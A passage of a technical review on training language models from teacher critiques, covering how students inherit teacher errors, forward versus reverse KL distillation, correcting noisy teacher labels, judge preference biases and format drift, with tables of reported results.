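When the student learns from a revised answer, a faulty critique does no direct harm if the revision is right. This happens in an example from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' training data. The task is to find the mass of nitride ions that contain 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divided by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom, although a nitride ion has 10. It was also off by a factor of ten when it multiplied by the atomic mass, and got about 80 grams.

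The teacher's critique corrected the 7 to 10 but did not report the second mistake. The revised answer was still correct, at about 5.6 grams, because the teacher redid the whole calculation. The omission therefore doesn't affect the target, and the student learns the right mass from this example.

The full method, Critique-Guided Distillation, used 100,000 examples, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. It raised the student's average on the five benchmarks from 41.3 to 46.9. Critique fine-tuning with the same teacher raised the average only to 41.5, and training on answers the teacher wrote without seeing the student's attempt raised it to 43.7. Learning from revisions gave a larger gain than learning to write the critiques, at least for this student.

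Critique fine-tuning does not use revised answers, so correct revisions cannot explain its success. In methods that do use them, revisions only partly protect the student from wrong critiques, because the same teacher usually writes both. If a critique contains a false objection, the teacher may revise the answer to match it.

### Critiques of other problems

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested whether the critique's content matters when the revised answer stays the same. They took about 10,000 problems and made three corpora with identical questions, first answers and revised answers. In the first, each critique addressed the answer it accompanied. In the second, every critique was the same sentence, saying the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected solution. In the third, each was a real critique from a different problem. They trained the student three times on each corpus and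 averaged the results. GSM8K, in the last column of the table, is a set of primary-school word problems.

| Critique in the training data | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 | 85.3 |
| Critique of this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |

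Training with the generic sentence in place of the critique still gave about 70% of the full gain on MATH-500 and about half on AMC23 and AIME24, even though the sentence contains no information about the mistake. That part of the gain must come mainly from the revised answers, while the rest depends on the critique's content.

When trained with critiques of other problems, the student scored 13.4 points lower on AMC23 than with relevant ones, and lower than before training. The scores varied little between repeated runs, but 13.4 points is only about five of the benchmark's 40 questions. On MATH-500, which has far more questions, the gap was 2.2 points. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that mismatched critiques mislead the student during training. That may partly explain the drop, but the unrelated critiques were also much longer than the generic sentence. Learning to answer alongside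 a page of irrelevant text may not prepare the student well for answering from the question alone.

A corpus can contain mismatched critiques if, for example, a software error pairs critiques with the wrong answers. A teacher usually makes a different kind of mistake. It discusses the right problem, and often the right step, but gives a wrong reason or objects to something correct. The experiment did not test critiques with this kind of mistake. It also kept the revised answers fixed, so it could not show what happens when a false critique makes the revised answer worse.

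### Critiques that are relevant but false

A false critique that looks relevant may do less harm than a mismatched one, since much of its content is usually true. Or it may do more harm, since the student can't easily recognise it as false. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues leave misleading critiques to future work. They describe one experiment as a test of critique correctness, but it varied the share of student answers that the critiques judged correct, which doesn't show whether the critiques themselves were true. The student did best with an even mix, averaging 39.9, compared with 38.6 when the critiques judged all the answers correct and 36.8 when they judged them all wrong.

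Two tests of finished students suggest that wrong critiques do more harm when they are plausible. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues gave their trained student a nonsensical critique that brought up the quadratic formula in a problem about prime numbers. The student ignored it and reached the right answer, 2310, while the untrained model was misled. Paul and colleagues tested a generator that had received only accurate feedback in training. When they replaced a quarter of its feedback with random feedback, it did worse than with an ordinary, imperfect critic, and when more than half was random, the feedback significantly harmed its results. The random feedback had the same form as real feedback and pointed to errors that an equation might well contain, so the generator had little basis for rejecting it. However, the first result comes from a few selected problems, and the student and the generator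 differ greatly in size and age.

The closest evidence about false critiques in training comes from video captions. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts criticised captions that a model had written, for example where it confused left and right or invented a camera movement. A model then rewrote each caption, and the experts corrected their critique until the caption was accurate. Varying the critiques' precision, recall and constructiveness (whether a critique explains how to fix the flaw) directly affected how well the trained models performed. A wrong statement about the direction of a camera movement is relevant, specific and easy to believe, much like a typical false claim of an error in a critique of a written answer.

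## When does a student copy its teacher's mistakes?

A student is most likely to copy a mistake that its teacher makes regularly on a kind of input the student can recognise. Scattered mistakes mostly disappear if the student always gives its most likely output, but they return when it samples its output. Some forms of on-policy distillation pass on a rare mistake quickly and others slowly. No method can identify a systematic mistake from the corpus alone.

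### 2,000 wrong verdicts

A student that perfectly fits a corpus of its teacher's critiques gives each verdict as often as the teacher does, including wrong ones. If a teacher writes 10,000 critiques of mathematical proofs and 2,000 end in the wrong verdict, the student will also give the wrong verdict on about 20% of such proofs.

If the wrong verdicts fall at random, the teacher is right 80% of the time on every kind of proof, and the student learns to give the right verdict a probability of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, where a model always writes its most probable token, the student gives the right verdict nearly every time and drops nearly all of its teacher's mistakes. Under sampling, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it is wrong about 20% of the time, like its teacher. A setting called temperature, τ, covers the range in between:

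$$p_\tau(\text{right}) = \frac{0.8^{1/\tau}}{0.8^{1/\tau} + 0.2^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and the student is right 80% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it is right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding and the student's accuracy approaches 100%.

Now suppose that all 2,000 wrong verdicts concern proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive something impossible, and that the teacher is wrong on every such proof. The corpus then has no correct verdicts on these proofs, so the student learns to be wrong on all of them, and a lower temperature doesn't help. An audit would find a 20% error rate in both corpora.

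Many real errors probably lie between these extremes. If the teacher is wrong on 40% of proofs by contradiction, a greedy student is right on all of them. If the teacher is wrong on 60%, the greedy student is wrong on all of them, which makes it worse than its teacher.

The student also has to be able to distinguish the kind of input on which the teacher errs. If it can't distinguish proofs by contradiction from other proofs, it can't find a pattern in the wrong verdicts, and the 8,000 right ones outweigh them. A more capable student may therefore learn a systematic error that a weaker one would not.

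A proof has only two possible verdicts, so the correct one is the teacher's most common verdict only if the teacher gives it more than half of the time. But the correct reason can be the most common even if the teacher gives it less than half of the time, because wrong reasons can differ from one another.

### Tests with scattered and consistent errors

*Transcendence* (2024) gives the general argument. A model that reproduces the mixture of its sources can't outperform the best of them, but low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote among the sources, which can outperform any single one.

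Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts about a set of fictional entities and held random false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on text generated from these beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Greedy decoding tends to pick the experts' most common answer, which is usually right because about 20 experts agree on the correct answer to each question while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

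A critique corpus often has only one teacher. The teacher's critiques vary from sample to sample, but a misconception is likely to recur in most of them. Adding teachers helps only if their misconceptions differ, and Abreu and colleagues point out that people who lack expertise in a subject often have the same misconceptions.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered errors with consistent ones. The study trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

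When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, it received about 49%, so the model showed no preference for the correct solution. Under greedy decoding, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with the consistent rule. Part of the gap arises because random errors are spread across different wrong answers, so each competes less strongly with the correct one. In a related test, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%.

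In another experiment, each wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts in a table, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn the pattern. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were unpredictable. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had just become less sure of the right one, which still beat the specific wrong answer from the table.

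A student does not always learn a consistent error. With one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation, the correct answer still got 55.6%. These models are also far smaller than commercial ones. But the test was easier on the student than the proofs example in one way, because every problem also came with a correct solution. In the proofs example, the teacher is wrong on every proof by contradiction, so the student never sees a correct verdict on one.

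Real errors seem to be harder to overcome than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes NoiseBench, a benchmark that tests how well models learn to find names in text when some of the training labels are wrong. The models had considerably more trouble with errors made by experts, crowdworkers, automatic tools and language models than with simulated errors. This is a reason to be cautious about the REFINER experiment, in which a model tolerated a large share of random feedback.

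### Forward and reverse KL

In on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own tokens, how readily the student picks up an error depends on how training measures the difference between the two models. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Let *q*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v* and *p*(*v*) the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

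Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it is large when the teacher often writes something the student almost never writes. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it is large when the student often writes something the teacher is unlikely to write.

Ordinary supervised training on the teacher's text, including critique fine-tuning, minimises forward KL. The loss in the previous section, −Σ *q* log *p*, equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so training the student cannot change that term.

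Both divergences are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, mistakes included. With unlimited training and a flexible enough student, minimizing either one would therefore give the same result. In practice training stops much earlier, so it matters how quickly the student picks up an error under each.

### An error planted in the teacher

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured this copying by training a known mistake into the teachers. The main task was to score eight products or reviews and return the scores as a list. They fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which 20% of the lists stopped after the seventh score. The teachers then stopped one score early in 19% to 22% of their sampled outputs, while the students at first did so in at most one of 808.

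Each student then went through 42 steps of on-policy distillation, with 128 prompts per step. The only planned difference between the two main versions was the direction of the KL divergence. For reference, the researchers also trained students on text the teacher had written, using a separate procedure with 71 steps. The table gives the teacher's error rate and the rise in each student's rate, in percentage points.

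| Student | Teacher's error rate (%) | Training on teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Students trained on the teacher's text made the error about as often as the teacher did. Forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL had almost no effect. The longer training on text doesn't explain the difference. The Qwen3 student's error rate still rose by 10.1 points when it was trained on the teacher's text from the same starting point as reverse KL, with the same number of steps and learning rate.

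Students trained with reverse KL can improve without picking up the error. In a longer run that started from a weaker student, the quality of the student's rankings rose from 0.598 to 0.688 on a standard scale, and none of 12,000 sampled outputs contained the error.

The same contrast appeared when the planted mistake was a repeated product ID in the middle of the list. It also appeared when the student wrote database queries, where the planted mistake was closer to one of substance. The teacher sometimes asked for two results instead of one, which left the query valid but changed its answer. When every training prompt involved this choice, the student trained with forward KL made the error 13.5% of the time, close to the teacher's 12.9%. The student trained with reverse KL made no such errors in 1,700 samples.

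### Why reverse KL passes on a rare error slowly

In the reverse-KL method the student picks a token, and the token's grade is

$$A(v) = \log q(v) - \log p(v)$$

The grade is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. Training then adjusts the token's logit, the internal score from which the model computes its probability. On average the adjustment is proportional to

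$$p(v)\,[A(v) - \bar A]$$

where *Ā* is the average grade of the tokens the student might pick. The factor *p*(*v*) is there because the student receives a grade only for what it writes. If it stops a list early once in a thousand attempts, the teacher gets only one chance in a thousand attempts to encourage that choice.

Take a choice between the error, which the student makes with probability *p* and the teacher with probability *q*, and one correct alternative. The error's grade exceeds the average by

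$$A(\text{error}) - \bar A = (1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Multiplying by *p* gives the adjustment to the error's logit. The alternative's logit moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the gap between them changes twice as fast. Per visit to this choice, and for equal step sizes, the gap moves by

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right], \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2(q-p)$$

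When the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student errs 0.07% of the time, the reverse-KL push is 0.0082 and the forward-KL push is 0.399, almost fifty times as large. If the student errs 10% of the time instead, the two are much closer, at 0.146 and 0.200. Both are zero when the student errs as often as the teacher (*p* = *q*).

Li and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations before testing this one. The first was that reverse KL changed the model less overall. At a learning rate ten times higher, reverse KL changed the parameters slightly more than forward KL did, yet it raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. The second was that the student never wrote the error, so the teacher never graded it. They tested this with a version of reverse KL that accounts for every possible token at each position, whether or not the student writes it. Only 2 of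 4,000 outputs from the Qwen3 student contained the error. This version still weights each token by the student's probability, so training does little to make the error more likely.

They then enlarged the reverse-KL gradient, the set of adjustments that training computes at each step, to the size it would have under forward KL, without changing its direction. They did this only at the choice after the seventh item. The error then appeared in 20% of the Qwen3 student's outputs and 24% of the Llama student's, up from none for the Llama student without the change.

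The opposite intervention shrank the forward-KL gradient at that one choice to its reverse-KL size. The error rate fell from 17% to 9% for Qwen3 and from 21% to zero for Llama. So the size of the gradient at the point of error explains the difference between forward and reverse KL on these two pairs of models, though it doesn't explain all of the forward-KL effect on Qwen3. Gradients from elsewhere in the text can also change this choice, because they update the same parameters.

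The formula predicts speed less well. It implies a rise of 1.7 points for the Qwen3 student after 42 steps of reverse KL, but the students showed essentially none. It also implies that no student would adopt the error within 210 steps, but some did.

### When reverse KL does pass on an error

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs adopted the error at roughly the teacher's rate. The other five made it in at most one of 800 outputs. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs adopted it persistently. A short run without the error is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would avoid it.

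A student adopts its teacher's error much faster if it already makes that error before training. The error rate of a Qwen3 student that started at 0.11% of outputs rose by 11.7 points within 42 steps, while the rate of one that started at 0.05% rose by only 1 point. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold for fast adoption was a starting rate somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.

A student can also pick up a teacher's rare error when the teacher corrects a related habit. One student often wrote lists with too many items and never too few. Its teacher, which had a planted error of sometimes stopping early, corrected the overlong lists but also raised the student's rate of early stops by 9 percentage points. A teacher without the planted error corrected the same habit and caused almost no early stops.

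In a much larger training run on mathematics, the student quickly adopted phrases that its teacher used naturally. Among 1,248 phrases that were absent from 1,024 of the student's initial answers, the student had closed 97% of the gap between its rate of use and the teacher's for a typical phrase by the end of training. The delay seen with planted errors may therefore not extend to all of a teacher's natural habits, although most of these phrases consisted of words the student already used, and the run involved about 57 times as much training by the researchers' measure.

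Standard tests can miss an error the student has picked up. After forward-KL training, the Qwen3 student stopped early in about 13% of sampled outputs, but 99.7% of its greedy outputs were valid. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, and an error with a probability of 13% is almost never that option. The same reasoning applies to the randomly scattered verdicts. Greedy tests did show some decline for Llama and Olmo, but the Qwen3 result means that testers need to check sampled outputs too.

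### From short lists to false critiques

Li and colleagues studied errors of format and errors in database queries, so applying their results to critiques is an inference. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" resembles the choice to end a list, because a single token can decide it. But the students in the main experiment almost never ended a list early, whereas a student that judges difficult proofs will often be wrong before training begins. Its error rate would normally be far above 0.3%, so reverse KL would probably offer little protection against a bias in the teacher's verdicts. It would offer even less to a student that starts as a copy of its teacher, with the same bias. The same reasoning applies to the teacher's tastes, which also recur across critiques and which many students already partly share.

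False reasons are longer than verdicts, and students learned long errors differently from short ones. In one experiment, the teacher sometimes replaced a product ID with a specific false ID ten tokens long. Forward KL taught the student to depart from the real IDs in 12.3% of its outputs, but the student never wrote the teacher's false ID. It rarely reached the later tokens of that ID in its own writing, so the teacher had little opportunity to teach them. A student might also learn to object to a particular step in a proof without learning its teacher's reason, and supply a different one. Critique fine-tuning trains the student on every token of the teacher's false reason, so it can teach the later tokens too.

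How the student is trained also matters when the critique serves as context. In the method of Jin and colleagues, a copy of the student reads the critique and grades the tokens of an answer written without it. Suppose the copy accepts a critique's false claim that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount. If the grades follow reverse KL, a student that sometimes makes this mistake could quickly learn to make it more often, while one that almost never makes it should change slowly.

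### What a developer can correct without outside information

Suppose the 2,000 proofs by contradiction are all valid and the teacher rejects every one. The questions, answers and verdicts in the corpus would be the same if the proofs were all invalid and the teacher were right. More verdicts from the same teacher would not distinguish the two cases.

Statisticians describe the problem with a transition matrix. For verdicts, each entry *T*ᵢⱼ(*x*) is the probability that the teacher gives verdict *j* on input *x* when the true verdict is *i*. The corpus shows only how often the teacher gives each verdict:

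$$P(\text{teacher gives } j \mid x) = \sum_i P(\text{truth is } i \mid x)\,T_{ij}(x)$$

A corpus can reveal the left side but not how to divide the right side into the truth and the teacher's errors. *Dual T* (2020) states that noisy labels cannot determine the matrix without some knowledge of the true labels. This is especially difficult when the error rate depends on the input, as it does here. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) deals with that case by assuming that similar inputs have similar error patterns. This assumption helps to apply what is known about one proof to similar ones, but it can't show that a teacher is wrong about all of them.

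A few true labels can make a teacher's error pattern identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it. According to *InstanT* (2023), more than three labelled examples of each class are enough under certain conditions, though four may not give a good estimate of the pattern. The theory also assumes that the noisy labels carry information about the true ones. A teacher that rejected every proof by contradiction, valid or not, would fail this condition.

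Even modest corrections depend on knowing what kinds of error the teacher makes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reduces the influence of probable errors when small models learn to find names from a language model's labels. This improved a standard accuracy score by 0.8 to 2.0 points on each of four datasets. The correction worked best when it matched the kinds of error the labelling model made. Those kinds varied from case to case, and measuring them required a small set of correct labels.

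The student's earlier training can provide information that the corpus lacks. For example, a student trained on mathematics textbooks before the corpus may be able to detect an error that the teacher makes consistently. But training the student to match the teacher pushes it to override what it learned earlier wherever the two disagree.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose using a biased teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of supplying the answers. Suppose a teacher always estimates 80% of the true value. If the true value is 100, a student that copies the teacher learns 80, however many examples it sees. If the teacher instead estimates how far that student is from the truth, it estimates the error of 20 as 16, and the student moves up to 96. The next correction takes it to 99.2.

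The method requires true answers to one set of questions, which the teacher uses to learn to predict the student's errors. The teacher then predicts the student's errors on other questions that have no known answers. For one family of statistical models, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that copying the teacher can leave an error that no amount of data removes, while their method reaches the best possible rate of improvement. They also tested it on small neural networks and image classification, but not on language models. In the numerical example, the correction works because the teacher detects part of every remaining error, and any error it missed entirely would never be corrected.

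Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, extend the idea to language models in theory and illustrate it with a model that gives a verdict of "yes" or "no". Their example has eight questions in two groups of four, and the student is too simple to distinguish between questions in the same group. The teacher is as good as possible on six questions. On the other two, one in each group, it slightly favours "yes", although the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

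The student has one logit for each group, and a logit of 0 means it says "yes" half the time. The best values are 0.5 and 0, so the student should lean towards "yes" only in the first group. Copying the teacher gives about 0.31 and 0.28, because the student averages the teacher's logits within each group. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a student close to its original state. Here the penalty divides both logits by the same number, so no penalty strength can produce 0.5 and 0. The teacher gives better verdicts overall than any student of this kind could, so choosing a teacher for its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

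True verdicts on a separate set of questions solve the problem in this example, even though nobody checks the original eight. Hu and colleagues use these verdicts to correct the teacher, then train the student on the corrected teacher's probabilities. Their proof assumes the same correction works for both sets of questions. When it works only approximately, an extra error remains, and the bound on that error grows with the length of the answer. So checked verdicts on school algebra would help with proofs by contradiction only to the extent that the teacher goes wrong in the same way on both.

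## How do the teacher's style and preferences reach the student?

A critique with no false statements can still change a student in ways the developer did not intend. The student may adopt the teacher's writing style and its preferences, meaning the qualities the teacher praises and the faults it overlooks. If both models come from the same base model, the student may also acquire traits that no reader could find in the text. Researchers have observed the first two effects in students trained on critiques, but the third only with other kinds of training.

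### A taste for GPT-4's answers

The complaint "this answer lacks depth" is hard to check because readers disagree about how much depth an answer needs. If a teacher makes this complaint about most short answers, the student can learn the pattern.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a preference of this kind in models trained on GPT-4's judgments. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to compare two answers, write a critique of both and then say which was better. They trained one version on GPT-4's critiques and verdicts, and another on those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 had written many of those answers.

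The researchers then tested both versions of the judge on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer and another model wrote the better one. The test's creators had deliberately made GPT-4's answers bad, for example by telling it to include factual errors or leave things out. Guessing would score 0.5. The judge trained on GPT-4's critiques scored 0.182, so it chose the bad answer about four times in five. The judge trained on GPT-3.5's critiques scored 0.269.

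Mistral scored only 0.322 before any of this training, so much of its attraction to these bad answers did not come from either teacher. The answers were probably fluent and detailed enough to mislead a small model. But GPT-4's material lowered the score by 14 points, and GPT-3.5's lowered it by only 5. On ordinary pairs rated by people, the GPT-4 version was slightly the better judge. It agreed with them 58.3% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 56.5% for the GPT-3.5 version, so a developer who measured only agreement with people would have picked the more biased judge.

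### Verdicts or wording?

To find out whether the bias came from the verdicts or the critiques, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which both teachers had given the same verdict. The two judges' training data then differed only in the text of the critiques. The table gives the judges' scores on the bias test for two training corpora.

| Corpus | Examples kept | Trained on GPT-3.5's critiques | Trained on GPT-4's critiques |
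|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | all | 0.269 | 0.182 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | same verdict | 0.230 | 0.180 |
| Preference Collection | all | 0.314 | 0.253 |
| Preference Collection | same verdict | 0.320 | 0.247 |

Even without the disputed verdicts, a gap remained in both corpora, which suggests that the wording of the critiques contributes to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that verdicts and critiques both contribute, because removing the disputed verdicts shrank the gap in the first corpus from 8.7 to 5.0 points. But that gap shrank only because the GPT-3.5 version got worse, and the gap in the second corpus grew slightly. The GPT-4 version scored almost the same with and without the disputed verdicts, so removing them did not reduce its bias.

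Two examples from the paper suggest that the wording of GPT-4's critiques can teach the judge to favor depth, even over doing what the user asked. In a training example, two answers fact-check a text about how the Earth would recover if humans disappeared. GPT-4 preferred the second for its rich information, deeper analysis and citations, but that answer cites no source and calls the same claim first not quite correct and then impossible to tell. In the test example, a user asks for two possible topics for a persuasive essay. One answer names two topics, and the other offers two questions for a classroom debate, with arguments for and against each. The trained judge chose the debate questions, praised their vividness and depth of knowledge, and wrongly wrote that they followed the request more closely.

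The experiment doesn't prove that praise of this kind causes the bias, because GPT-4's critiques may also differ from GPT-3.5's in length, accuracy or ease of imitation, and any of these could affect the student. The student may also favour long, detailed answers rather than GPT-4's answers as such. The test can't separate the two because GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in it. Testing the student on equally polished bad answers from another model would show which it favours. The scores have no error ranges, although the gap runs in the same direction in all four comparisons. Verdicts that both teachers got wrong can't explain the gap, since both students learned them.

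### Repairing the critiques with a second model

Liu and colleagues' repair uses a second, cheaper model, the assistant, which they assume does not share GPT-4's taste for its own answers. The assistant first judges the same pairs. The examples on which it agrees with the teacher serve to train a small scoring model to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. For each pair in the corpus, let *y*⁺ be the answer that the verdict favours and *y*⁻ the other. The scoring model gives the margin

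$$t = \log\frac{M(y^+ \mid x)}{M_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{M(y^- \mid x)}{M_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

where *M* is the scoring model after this training and *M*₀ the same model before it. The margin is large when training made the favoured answer much more probable relative to the other. Examples with a margin below 5 are dropped, on the reasoning that their verdicts are doubtful.

The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and writes a new critique that combines this list with the teacher's critique. In the new critique, serious flaws such as irrelevance should outweigh praise for vividness. The student trains on these new critiques.

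With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the score on the bias test rose from 0.182 to 0.391. Filtering only the verdicts raised it to 0.274, and rewriting only the critiques raised it to 0.335, which again suggests that the text of the critiques matters more than the verdicts. When the assistant rephrased the teacher's critiques without looking for flaws, the score reached 0.320.

Even the repaired judge chose the worse answer about 61% of the time. The gain also depended on the margin cut-off, with a score of 0.277 at a cut-off of 0 and 0.239 at 10. Nobody checked whether the flaws the assistant listed were real, so the method may replace some of GPT-4's preferences with the assistant's false criticisms.

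### Markdown and length

Preferences about the form of an answer are easier to measure. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers to judge. Both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The markdown score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown version minus the share in which it chose the prose. The length score works the same way for pairs in which one answer elaborated on the other without adding facts.

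| Judge | Markdown score | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. To test this, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models between 73% and 97%. Such a small sample gives only a rough figure for human taste, but some of the models chose markdown much more often than the two people did.

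The models differed more on length. Three favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version. When the shorter version left out content, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so a failure to recognise complete answers doesn't explain these preferences.

These were comparisons of two answers, and Soumik did not train students on them. But a teacher that prefers bullet points could pass that preference on in all three uses of critiques. When the critique is the target, the student learns to praise bullet points. When it is the context, the revised answer gains bullet points and the student learns to write them. When it is the reward, the student scores higher with each bullet point it adds, and can keep adding them for as long as training continues. GPT-4o, the teacher in the main critique fine-tuning experiment, was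 the most neutral of the five models on both counts, so that corpus may contain little of either preference. The same method could have had quite different side effects with another teacher. All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so developers would have to measure their own teacher's preferences.

Soumik recommends putting answers into one format before a model judges them, which removes formatting as a cue. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped less, lowering the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the methods tested reduced the preference for longer answers in every model.

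### Preference leakage

A student that has absorbed a teacher's tastes will look especially good to that teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this problem for model-written training data in general. One model generates the data, a student trains on it, and a judge scores the student's answers. If the judge is related to the model that generated the data, the scores may be too high:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[S_J(y \mid x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[S_{J'}(y \mid x)]$$

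Here *y* is the student's answer to question *x*, *S*_J is the score from the related judge *J*, and *J*′ is an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality.

Suppose GPT-4 writes critiques that praise depth, and a student trained on them starts giving longer and more elaborate answers. If GPT-4 then evaluates the student, it may give it higher scores even though people would see no improvement. Mathematics benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing the student's result with a known answer. Tests of advice or conduct usually have no such answer and often use a model as judge, so the risk is greatest for training meant to shape a model's values.

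An unrelated judge model reduces the problem only if it doesn't share the teacher's preferences. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown, so a judge from one of these companies might not detect that a teacher from another had made its student overuse bullet points.

Models can also overrate their own critiques. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on beginners' answers to programming questions. Three researchers rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', but o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did.

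### Format drift

Critique fine-tuning teaches the student to write critiques, and its ordinary answers can start to resemble them. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the original model with one version trained to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques and another trained with Critique-Guided Distillation to write revised answers.

| Test | Original model | Learned to write critiques | Learned to write revisions |
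|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.9 | 55.6 | 76.1 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 37.8 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Varied hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 48.3 | 44.2 | 47.1 |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | 59.7 | 60.3 | 64.6 |

After the model learned to write critiques, its IFEval score fell by 21.3 points, a far larger drop than on any other test. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the loss to drift in the format of the student's output. The same parameters produce critiques and answers, so training that makes critiques more likely can also change what the model writes when nobody has asked for one. In the critique corpus, every question and answer is followed by an assessment that ends with a verdict. The student gets no practice following instructions such as using exactly three bullet points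 or no capital letters. If it treats a new request even slightly like its training examples, it may comment on the task or add a verdict, which can break the required format even when the content is right.

This would explain why the damage is so uneven, with the student losing nothing on coding and little on TruthfulQA. It would also explain why mathematics scores don't reveal the damage. A mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final result, and the student's mathematics scores rose slightly.

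Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that the problem is inherent in learning to write critiques, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the critique-writing student had a different teacher and half as many examples. They found that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the problem, since students trained on ordinary answers scored 76.6 and 77.5 on IFEval. They also multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by five. The critique-writing student's average score fell by 9.2 points, while the revision-writing student's fell by 2.6. This fits the idea that pushing a model more strongly towards critiques makes it worse at other things.

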